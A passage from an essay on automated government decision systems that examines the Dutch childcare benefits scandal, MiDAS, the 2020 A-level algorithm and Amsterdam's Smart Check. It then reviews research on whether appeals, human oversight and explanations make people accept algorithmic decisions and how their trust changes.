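Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and paid part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire year's benefit. Suppose a nursery charged €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could prove payments of only €11,500. They would have owed the full €10,000 under this rule, but only about €417 if the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the unproven payments.

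The authority also used software to decide which claims to examine more closely. The software learned from past cases, gave each claim a risk score and sent the highest-scoring claims to officials, who didn't learn why those claims had been selected. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious outside the software. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), parents lost their benefit without being given any reasons. The Associated Press reported that a simple administrative mistake could start a fraud investigation.

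The risk score influenced whom the authority investigated, and the recovery rule determined how much they lost. A fairer score would have reduced the discrimination, but it would not have reduced what a family lost over a missing receipt. Someone who could override the score but not the rule could only have spared people an investigation.

Parents could appeal as far as the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, but it upheld the strict rule for years. Its chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the court had long been unaware that the debts were ruining families. In NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), he explains that the tax authority had always told the judges it would arrange affordable repayments. But the authority had often refused parents a normal payment plan because it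 regarded them as fraudsters.

Missing information explains only part of this. A parent who had to repay €10,000 over a missing €500 had a strong argument even if she could afford the instalments. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its reading of the law and allowed the authority to reduce benefits proportionally. Parliament hadn't changed the law first, so the judges could have done this earlier.

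The authority had also received clear warnings. In March 2017 one of its own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had wrongly stopped the benefits of a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the same actions that August.

A parliamentary committee published the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) after questioning officials and ministers under oath. DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the committee found ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges shared the blame with the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

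Compensation has been slow. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that many parents were still waiting for it, and that one couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reported that a second inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, found that cuts and digitisation had left people with less help filling in forms, while stricter laws made agencies punish innocent mistakes more severely.

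### Fraud findings that few people saw

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period, which made it look as if she had worked in weeks when she hadn't. It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any official looking at her case. She then had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

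Claimants could appeal within 30 days, but many learned of the fraud finding only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. A group of them sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that August. It later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and reversed 93%. The state refunded about $21 million, but some people had already gone bankrupt. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a separate case.

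### A reversal in four days

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from its results in previous years, and the ranking determined who got them. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics student was unlikely to get it, however good she was. Where a school had very few students in a subject, the model relied more on the teachers' estimates.

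Ofqual published the results on 13 August, along with a 319-page technical report. The model had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades. Students could appeal only through their schools and on narrow grounds. After days of protest, the government announced on 17 August that students would receive the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's.

The reversal had drawbacks. Some students had already lost university places, and the share of grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. Teachers had probably been generous, so the new grades contained errors too, though mostly in the students' favour.

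Australians had a real right to appeal Robodebt decisions, but their appeals left the system intact. English students had only a weak right of appeal, yet the government scrapped the grading system within days. This doesn't show that appeals are less useful than protests, because the circumstances also differed. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had submitted. Robodebt's letters arrived over several years, and each recipient could easily think the mistake was their own.

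### A pilot designed to be stopped

Amsterdam wanted to use software called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city knew about the childcare benefits affair. It left out nationality, consulted outside experts and published information about the design. An advisory council that included welfare recipients still opposed the project.

When developers tested an early version of Amsterdam's system, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. They adjusted the training data to remove this bias and tried the new version on real applications in 2023. The new version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam published its evaluation and dropped the project.

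Sania and colleagues include Smart Check, along with Chinese and Russian surveillance systems, among the six systems they use to study how AI can support authoritarian practices. The decision to stop Smart Check shows that a safeguard worked, whatever risks the system's design carried. The city had planned to judge the pilot by its results, and hadn't yet dismissed the caseworkers or promised voters any savings.

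| Case | What people could find out | Who could stop it | How long it ran | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A discrepancy or a debt, but not the calculation | The department, ministers or a court | More than four years | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Often no reasons | The tax authority, ministers, parliament or the Council of State | Most of the 2010s | A new reading of the law, after growing public and political pressure |
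| MiDAS | Notices that many people never saw | The agency, the state government or a court | 22 months | The agency, after claimants sued |
| A-level grading | The grade and a long technical report | Ofqual or ministers | Four days | Public protest |
| Smart Check | Design documents and an evaluation | The city government | A pilot of a few months | Poor results in the pilot |

### Why people didn't use their power

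In each of the long-running failures, someone had the power to stop the system. In Australia, the head of Human Services, or a minister with the Cabinet's support, could have suspended averaging at any time. The people who understood the problem best usually had less power. Colleen Taylor could report what she saw in people's files, but she couldn't change the scheme. Tribunal members could set aside only one debt at a time.

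One explanation is that the people with power didn't know enough. This fits the Ombudsman and, to some extent, the Dutch judges. Australian officials also worked to hide the 2014 advice, which suggests they expected it to matter. But a lack of information doesn't explain the conduct of the officials themselves, who had read the advice. Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems but never took delivery of PwC's critical report. People who expect bad news can avoid asking for it, so their incentives sometimes explain why they lack information.

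Australia and Michigan had strong financial incentives to keep their systems running. Australian ministers had promised the Robodebt savings in the budget, and admitting that income averaging was unlawful would have meant repaying money as well as losing those savings. Fraud penalties brought Michigan tens of millions of dollars. The British government, by contrast, saved nothing by defending its grading model. A system is also much easier to stop when a replacement is ready. Britain could use the teachers' estimates, and Amsterdam could carry on with its existing procedure.

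The best evidence that incentives mattered comes from Australia. The department had roughly the same powers in 2017 as in 2019, and it already had access to advice that averaging was probably unlawful. By late 2019 it also had the Solicitor-General's opinion and faced a court case that its own lawyers said it couldn't properly defend. Continuing had become riskier than stopping, and the government announced the change eight weeks after receiving the opinion.

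The Dutch case shows that better incentives and information might not be enough. A conscientious official who thought the law required full repayment would have applied the rule. That official could have corrected a wrong date or a lost payment, but the family with the missing €500 needed someone to change the rule or interpret it differently.

One remedy is to turn the power to stop a system into a duty. For example, when a tribunal rejects the reasoning behind thousands of decisions, the operator could be required to appeal promptly or stop using that reasoning. Australian departments already had a similar agreement on which tribunal decisions they should refer to each other and consider appealing, but nobody made them keep to it. So a duty would need someone outside the department to enforce it.

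The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions on important legal questions, so that officials could no longer hide them. It also recommended that automated systems come with a plain explanation, published rules and a clear route to review. It suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems, but didn't explicitly give it the power to halt them. Another auditor might well have found the fault in averaging, but several people had already found it by 2017. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle.

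### What failures can prove about necessity

A power to intervene may make a large difference even though officials in these cases had it and the harm continued. Inquiries investigate disasters, and they rarely examine systems that someone quietly corrected after a week. Suppose a country has 200 automated systems. Someone has a real power to stop 180 of them, and 9 of these (5%) fail badly. Nobody has such a power over the other 20, and 4 of these (20%) fail badly. Lacking the power makes failure four times as likely in this example, yet someone could have stopped 9 of the 13 systems whose failures reach an inquiry.

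The same problem affects the opposite conclusion. One can't show that a power to intervene prevents disasters by pointing to Amsterdam, because a city that publishes its evaluations and consults its critics probably differs from the Michigan agency in many other ways. Explanations were also poor in the three long-running failures, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of not intervening. The A-level case suggests that publicity can help a great deal when ministers are able to reverse a decision and have reason to fear the public. (How such failures affect trust in the longer term is a separate question.)

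Counting failures also can't show whether a system was legitimate. Human Services had no legal authority to create debts by averaging alone, so the false debts would have been illegitimate even if someone had stopped the scheme after a week.

The long-running cases show that a formal power to intervene is not sufficient for legitimacy. They can't show whether such a power is necessary, because in all five of these cases somebody could change the system. That would take evidence about a system that nobody could change, like the one at the tenant's council.

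## Do people accept decisions more readily when someone can change them?

The tenant might want to appeal against the refusal of her housing benefit because an appeal could get her the money, and because it could show that the council thinks she deserves a hearing. Psychologists who study procedural justice, which is how fair people think a decision-making process is, disagree about how much each reason matters.

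In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker argued that people value a procedure for the control it gives them over the outcome. On this view, people like appeals because appeals can correct mistakes. Lind and Tyler's *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) put more weight on what people infer from a procedure about their standing. An official who listens to a tenant treats her as someone whose views count, and she may value that even if she loses her appeal.

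The two explanations lead to different predictions when people's views can't affect the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision. Folger (1977) found that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their results. These findings are evidence against the idea that people care only about outcomes. Outcomes may still matter, since people may value a hearing much more when it can affect the decision.

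*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. This held even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts appreciably. But these people were choosing a tool for their own use, whereas the tenant must live with a decision the council's software made about her. Evidence about acceptance should come from people in a position closer to hers.

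### What job seekers wanted from hiring software

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They recruited 1,919 US job seekers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person saw eight pairs of invented hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be judged by.

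The researchers randomly varied six features. The AI decided alone, screened out some applicants before a human decided among the rest, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It might also offer an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), or a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal), and it might undergo an independent bias audit.

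Because the features varied at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. For example, offering an appeal raised the probability that participants chose a system from 42.3% to 57.9%, or by about 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 0.287 |
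| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of the AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Participants valued having a human in charge about as much as sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. They valued an appeal more than twice as much as an audit. This is unsurprising, since an audit might improve the system but gives a rejected applicant nothing she can use herself.

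An explanation had almost as large an effect as an opt-out. But about half of the systems with an explanation also offered an appeal, so the figure averages over systems with and without one, and may not hold for a council that gives reasons without remedies. Wang and colleagues tested whether an explanation had a larger effect when a human made the decision, but they don't report whether it had a smaller effect without an appeal, which is the tenant's situation. Their published data would allow someone to check.

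As earlier evidence showed, people who review an algorithm's output sometimes make it less accurate. An employer could therefore add a human reviewer and wrongly reject more applicants as a result, and applicants could still like the system better.

### Why errors did not make appeals more popular

An appeal had practically the same effect on participants' choices whether the system's error rate was 10% or 30%; the estimated difference was 0.001. If participants had wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have wanted them more at the higher rate. Out of 100 qualified applicants, an appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 at an error rate of 10% and 15 at 30%.

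A small estimate can mean that an experiment was too imprecise to detect a larger change. Wang and colleagues therefore decided beforehand to treat changes of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and checked whether their data ruled out anything larger. For appeals, the plausible range was −0.020 to 0.022, well within that limit. The ranges for the opt-out and the audit were also within it.

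Human involvement didn't become more valuable as the error rate rose, either. It raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, by 0.289 at 20% and by 0.239 at 30%. Whether the drop at 30% is statistically significant depends on how one analyses the data, so it is only weak evidence of a decline.

Another comparison supports this. Participants preferred an AI that only made suggestions to one that screened applicants first, but by just 0.030, and the preference didn't grow as errors became more common. A human can see every application when the AI only makes suggestions, whereas no human sees the applicants rejected by the screening AI, so nobody can reverse those rejections at that stage. Participants still liked having a human decide even when that human would never see the rejected applications.

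These findings fit the view that people value procedures partly as a sign of respect, but they don't establish it. The survey didn't tell participants how often appeals succeeded, so they had to guess. Suppose they assumed that employers with less accurate systems also run less effective appeals, so that appeals reverse half of wrongful rejections when the error rate is 10% but only a sixth when it is 30%. Appeals would then help 5 out of every 100 applicants in either case, and someone who cared only about getting the job would value them equally in both. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of doubt about appeals, and also that participants may have taken an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate.

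Even the best system in the experiment rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so appeals could still correct many mistakes. A cleaner test would use a system that never wrongly rejected anyone. If people still valued an appeal then, it would have to be for some reason other than correcting mistakes. There is some evidence that accuracy affects how people value procedures. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people valued being able to interpret an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy tested, but considered it less important as accuracy rose.

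The choices were hypothetical, too. Participants could choose an appeal without having to go through one, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail. They also had to pick one of the two systems, even if they would have refused both. No employer had just turned them down. Earlier research suggests that procedures matter most to people who have received a bad result, so rejected applicants might care more about having an appeal than these participants did, and much more about whether it works.

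### When a human only supervises

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a different result for human involvement. They told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants read how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have changed the decision, while others saw only which facts the bank had asked for. Participants also read either that the process was fully automated or that a bank employee checked the system's decisions when its confidence was low.

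Kim's right to challenge the refusal also varied. Kim either had no appeal, could object and add new information before the same system reconsidered, or could ask a human for a new decision based on the original information. Participants then rated how fair the information and the procedure were on a scale from −3 to 3.

Explanations improved ratings of the information, and both kinds of appeal improved ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it had none. If anything, participants thought the process slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved. Yet in their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included an employee.

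The effect of appeals is partly due to how the procedure was rated. One of the seven questions was whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and appeals affected the answers to that question by far the most, as expected when participants had just read that Kim could appeal. The questions about having a voice are more informative. Ratings of Kim's voice averaged −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a human would decide afresh. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed negative, at −1.21 and −1.30 with the two kinds of appeal. So an appeal made the procedure seem fairer, but participants still thought Kim had little say in it.

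The form of the appeal seems to matter more when people can compare several. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them and to judge different kinds of review. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants thought the fairest kind let them supply new information, because it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who did it. Yurrita's participants each saw only one of two kinds of appeal, and they rated the two about equally.

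Appeals don't always help, either. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made people think a decision process was fairer.

### When a human decides

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found much more support for human involvement. It studied software that Amsterdam had planned to use to find illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their own properties. Most thought software would be good at processing reports, and several thought officials could catch its errors and understand an owner's circumstances.

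The researchers then gave 223 other people a description of such a system. In one version, the city sent a property owner a warning letter based on the AI's assessment. In the other, an official evaluated the AI's output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the combination of human and AI higher than the AI alone on capability, benevolence and integrity. They also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. But they didn't consider either version benevolent, with average ratings of −0.49 with an official and −1.68 without one on a scale from −3 to 3.

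The interviews predicted some of these ratings poorly. Of the 21 interviewees, 20 judged the decision-maker's integrity partly by how the system reached its conclusions, and they wanted to know which rule an owner had broken. In the experiment, however, using clear rules instead of a calculated probability had no overall effect on ratings of integrity. People may ask for things in an hour's conversation that don't change their opinion when they read a short description.

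Yurrita and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the studies disagree about human involvement. One is that participants in the rental study were asked about the decision-maker before they were asked about fairness. The other is that the humans had different jobs. The bank's software decided about Kim under an employee's supervision, whereas in the rental study an official decided with advice from the AI. The second explanation would also fit the hiring experiment, in which a human made the final decision about everyone the AI hadn't already screened out. In an earlier experiment that Yurrita's team cites, a human supervised every automated decision, and the researchers still found no evidence that people thought this was fairer. So the fact that the bank employee checked only some of the cases may not be why she made no difference.

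The difference in jobs is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it directly. The studies also differ in setting, since customers can try another bank but can't choose another city government. The rental study also asked about benevolence and integrity, and a person may score better than a machine on these almost by definition. However, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) found that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer. A better test would describe the same refusal to everyone and vary only whether an official decides with the AI's advice or supervises the AI's decision.

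If acceptance does depend on the human's role, a power to override decisions, like the one in the EU AI Act, may do little to increase it when the person holding that power rarely intervenes. The power might prevent many mistakes, but people may still see the decisions as the machine's.

### Reasons that explain nothing

Unlike these experiments, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested an empty explanation. Its 4,250 participants in Germany read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual nursery place, and a student applying for a master's course. They then read the authority's decision in each case. Some participants saw decisions signed by an official, and others saw notices stating that the process was fully automated.

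The researchers also varied the reasons given. In the nursery case, some participants saw only the refusal. Others also read that the authority allocated places according to the "applicable regulations", with no details about this child. A third group read the general criteria. The rest read the criteria and an individual reason, either that the nurseries the mother had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered nurseries further away.

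Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. Compared with no reasons, individual reasons raised this average by 1.1 to 1.2 points for automated decisions and by less for human ones. Without reasons, people rated human decisions about 0.6 points fairer than automated ones, and individual reasons narrowed the gap to about 0.2.

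The empty sentence also raised ratings, though by less, adding about 0.3 points for automated decisions and about 0.4 for human ones. When an official had signed the decision on the university application, participants thought the empty sentence was about as fair as the individual reasons. Henning and Langenbach suggest that people may treat a reference to rules as a minimum standard of explanation, since it at least implies that nobody acted on a whim.

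This finding is useful to a council that wants its letters to seem fair, but it doesn't show that people would accept an explanation in place of a way to change the decision. The researchers didn't vary whether applicants could appeal. People in Germany can normally challenge a public authority's decision, so many participants may have assumed that these applicants could too. Telling half of the participants that nobody could change the result might have lowered their ratings considerably, even with a full explanation.

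The studies therefore measured quite different things, which accounts for part of their disagreement:

| Study | Whose case people considered | What the human did | What people judged | Effect of the human | Effect of an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Their own, hypothetically | Made the final decision, sometimes after AI screening | Which of two systems they preferred | Large | Positive, about half as large |
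| Yurrita and colleagues (2023) | An invented bank customer's | Checked low-confidence decisions | Fairness of the information and procedure | None found | Procedure seemed fairer |
| Yurrita and colleagues (2025) | An invented property owner's | Decided with the AI's advice | Qualities of the decision-maker, and fairness | Positive | Not tested |
| Henning and Langenbach | Three invented applicants' | Signed the decision | Fairness of the outcome and treatment | Positive, but smaller with individual reasons | Not tested |

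### Could a powerless appeal win acceptance?

Suppose the council sets up a panel to hear tenants whose claims have failed. Its members listen politely to each tenant for twenty minutes and take notes, but they have no authority to change anything. Would the tenant see the refusal more favourably afterwards?

The tenant might accept the decision more readily even if her appeal can't change it. In the 1990 experiment, people thought a decision was fairer when they could speak about it, even if they spoke too late to affect it. The job seekers valued an appeal without knowing whether it would succeed, and people also responded to a reason that contained no information. But Yurrita's participants thought that Kim had little voice even with an appeal that could change the result, so the tenant may well realize that an appeal that can't change hers gives her no real say.

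An experiment could settle more of this if it told people how much power the appeal had. Researchers could divide people whose applications had failed into four groups:

- The first has no appeal.
- The second has an appeal and knows that it has never changed a decision.
- The third has the same powerless appeal but doesn't know that it is powerless.
- The fourth has an appeal and knows that it corrects 40% of wrong decisions.

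If people want only to have mistakes corrected, those who know their appeal can't change the decision should be no happier than those who have no appeal. If they want only a respectful hearing, they should be as happy with an appeal that can't change the decision as with one that can. Under either explanation, people who don't know their appeal is powerless might be as happy as those whose appeal works. That would show how much acceptance an operator could gain by not disclosing its reversal rate.

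Even if the respect explanation is right, an appeal that can't change the decision isn't respectful. If the council lets the tenant believe that the panel might help her, it misleads her and wastes her time, and she feels respected only because she doesn't know this. The council could instead tell her that the panel can't change her refusal but will pass her comments to the councillors who set the rules. She might reasonably value that chance to comment, even though it isn't an appeal.

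A panel with no power to change decisions would leave every wrong refusal in place, even if it halved complaints. So people's acceptance of decisions doesn't show that anyone can correct a wrong one. It shows even less about whether the council has the right to decide, because that right doesn't depend on what people believe.

Acceptance also doesn't reliably show that people think a system is legitimate, because some people go along with a system even though they doubt its right to decide. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether employers that use AI in hiring have the right to decide this way, and whether they would apply to such employers. On a five-point scale, belief in that right averaged 2.85 and willingness to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% of participants, or 150 people, doubted that employers had the right but intended to apply anyway. An employer that receives plenty of applications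 therefore can't conclude that applicants approve of its system. The council can conclude even less from the number of claims it receives, because tenants have no alternative.

That question was about AI hiring in general, and the researchers didn't ask it separately for systems with and without an appeal. The other three experiments measured fairness, which is related to legitimacy but isn't the same. A tenant could think the council treated her fairly and still deny that it should use software to decide housing claims. The experiments therefore provide decent evidence that people prefer systems in which a human decides or an appeal is possible, but very little evidence that these features persuade people that an operator has the right to decide.

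The preferences may be more useful as evidence of people's standards for justifying power, which Beetham wanted researchers to study. The job seekers wanted an appeal even when the system made relatively few mistakes, which suggests that many of them would not accept accuracy alone as a reason to have no appeal. The council could find out whether tenants hold the same standard by asking them what a refused applicant should be able to do about a mistake, before telling them what its own panel can change.

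## How does trust change with experience?

The tenant will probably claim housing benefit again. By her third letter from the council, she will know whether its mistakes get corrected, which someone reading about an invented applicant can only guess. Most experiments on the fairness of automated decisions ask for people's opinions once. Researchers who follow people for longer often say they are studying "trust", but they use the word for at least three things:

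- Reliance is a user's willingness to follow a system's advice. The council's clerk relies on the software if he uses its figure instead of working out the claim himself.
- Acceptance is an affected person's willingness to go along with decisions about her.
- Public confidence is the belief of people in general that an institution does its job properly. It includes the views of residents who have never claimed a benefit.

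Trust can change differently for different people. The clerk might rely on the software more each month because it saves him time, while tenants become angrier about its decisions and other residents hear nothing about it. Most of the longer experiments measure reliance, so they give little evidence about how tenants' trust changes.

### Relying on a system that makes mistakes

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three online sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and earned a bonus for finding it. They could check the houses themselves or ask a system for a suggestion. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups, one for each possible sequence of sessions with an accurate or inaccurate system.

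When the system was always wrong, the share of participants who asked for its suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. When it was always right, this share barely changed, but among those who looked at the suggestion, the share who submitted it rose from 35% in the first search to 89% in the last.

In the group whose system was inaccurate in the first session and accurate in the next two, average trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Trust fell significantly whenever an inaccurate session followed an accurate one.

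Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter a great deal. Their main evidence is that people whose only accurate session came first reported more trust, averaged over all three sessions, than people whose only accurate session came last. But slow changes in trust could produce this result even if the first session had no special influence. Suppose everyone starts at 4 on a seven-point scale, and each session moves them halfway towards 6 if the system is accurate or towards 2 if it isn't:

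| Only accurate session | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Last | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The first group has the higher average because its good experience could affect the ratings in two more sessions. This can't fully explain the difference, since the same calculation predicts that order should also matter for people with two accurate sessions, and the study found no significant difference among them. By the end, however, the second group trusts the system more, and an operator that has just repaired a faulty system should care more about final trust than about the average.

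*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022) followed 401 participants for 18 days as they made financial predictions with advice from either an algorithm or a person. Over the whole period, participants used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm. This penalty followed a logarithmic curve, so most of the change came early and then levelled off. Because the penalty held over the period as a whole, the levelling off doesn't mean that participants forgave the algorithm.

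Some people keep adjusting their trust for longer. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (2024), 427 people predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers' use of an inaccurate algorithm fell significantly over that time, a trend that differed from that of other participants. Using an inaccurate algorithm less is sensible, and doesn't show that engineers are prejudiced against algorithms, as the title might suggest. It would be a problem only if they also abandoned accurate algorithms or turned to something worse.

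### Recovering from one bad experience

A system that is usually right but occasionally makes a mistake is a different case. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, gave 87 people a series of forecasting tasks with an adviser of this kind. The study couldn't confirm that people relied less on the algorithm immediately after bad advice, and its estimates suggested that they gave the algorithm's advice more weight as the tasks continued. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in reliance.

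*The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, 2022) also found that more people used an algorithm as the rounds went on. At first, people were more likely to adopt it if they knew their peers had used it successfully or if switching to it cost little. These differences later shrank, which suggests that people's own experience can partly replace what they hear from others.

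Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied these reactions round by round. Participants played rock–paper–scissors in sets of 50 rounds. In each round, they made a provisional choice, received an algorithm's recommendation and decided whether to switch. Early errors by the algorithm made them less likely to follow it, while early successes made them more likely to. Participants who had rejected the advice tended to reject it again, whereas those who had accepted it responded more to the round's outcome.

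The players could see after every round whether the advice would have helped, even when they had ignored it. A clerk who overrides the council's software usually never learns whether he was right, so he may find it harder to correct a bad first impression. Field studies that Gill and colleagues review suggest that experience doesn't always change people's minds. Store managers in one study kept their original attitude to an algorithm even after it had produced good results. In another, diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm after they made mistakes themselves, but not after the algorithm made mistakes.

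These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate persistent errors from a single mistake. People tend to use a system less over time if it keeps getting things wrong, but they can come back to it after one mistake if it then performs well. However, everyone in these studies was free to ignore the advice, unlike the tenant, who has to live with a refusal.

### Staying in a system that decides about you

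In *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) studied people in a position closer to hers. In their first experiment, 809 Americans played small-business owners who could apply for a loan in each of up to ten rounds. Each application cost 50 coins, and players received 100 coins if an AI system approved it. After the first round, players could leave at any time with their remaining coins, which the researchers converted into real money.

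The game assigned each player to a red or a blue group and gave her a credit score. For some players, the system treated both groups alike, approving 70% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores. For others, it favoured the red group:

| Applicant | Chance of approval | Average gain or loss per application |
|---|---|---|
| Red, high score | 90% | +40 coins |
| Red, low score | 40% | −10 coins |
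| Blue, high score | 50% | 0 coins |
| Blue, low score | 20% | −30 coins |

After each round, players saw how the system had treated more than a thousand simulated applicants from both groups. On average, whether the system treated the groups equally had no detectable effect on how long players stayed or how fair they thought it was. But players in the group it disfavoured left about 0.7 rounds earlier and rated it less fair.

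A second experiment, with 636 people, tested whether players cared about their own chances or about how those chances compared with the other group's. Everyone was in the red group and had the same chances as under the equal system. Only the blue group's chances varied, and this made almost no difference to how long players stayed. When Gemalmaz and Yin combined the two experiments, a player with a 70% chance of approval stayed about one and a half rounds longer than a similar player with a 30% chance.

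Ratings of fairness followed a different pattern. Players in the second experiment thought the system was fairer when it favored the blue group over their own than when it treated both groups equally. Comments and further analysis suggested that they liked a system that approved more people overall, even if the extra approvals went to others. So losing money could lead a player to leave a system she thought was fair, and winning could keep her in one she thought was unfair. Continued use doesn't imply approval, as with the job seekers who doubted employers' right to use AI but would apply anyway.

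The game can't show whether repeated decisions made players more or less accepting, because they rated the system's fairness only once, after finishing, and by then some had seen many more decisions than others. Nobody could appeal or receive an explanation. Gemalmaz and Yin contrast their result with an earlier one-off experiment in which equal treatment of groups did make a system seem fairer. They suggest people who can return or leave may focus more on what they gain. Another possible reason is that the red and blue groups have no history like that of race and gender.

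### When speaking up never helps

A person can learn more from an appeal than from a loan game. Folger (1987) argues in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace* that people judge a procedure by the results they expect it to produce on average, not by one result. He offers this to explain why people in Thibaut and Walker's experiments didn't think a procedure was less fair after losing a single case.

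If he is right, a run of results should affect people much more than a single one. Suppose the tenant thinks there is an 80% chance that the council's appeal panel is genuine and corrects 60% of wrong refusals, and a 20% chance that it never corrects any. One win would show her that the panel is genuine, but she appeals against three wrong refusals in successive years and loses each time. By the rules of probability, her confidence that it is genuine should fall to 62% after the first loss, 39% after the second and 20% after the third.

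Few tenants will have three strong appeals, so most would learn slowly from their own cases. They could learn much faster from neighbours, an advice centre or published figures on how often the panel corrects mistakes. Tenants might therefore keep trusting an ineffective panel for years if those who lose don't talk to one another.

A stronger claim in research on voice, known as the frustration effect, is that people who repeatedly speak up and see nothing change can end up feeling worse treated than if nobody had asked them. If this is right, a council that sets up a powerless panel to calm people down could eventually upset them more.

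The evidence for the effect is mixed. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, acknowledge conflicting findings on whether voice makes procedures seem fairer at all. In a thesis, *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness*, people received repeated feedback after having no control, a voice, or control over the decision. More control generally went with higher fairness ratings, so repetition didn't produce a general backlash. People who had no control performed better on a later brainstorming task, but that doesn't measure how fairly treated they felt.

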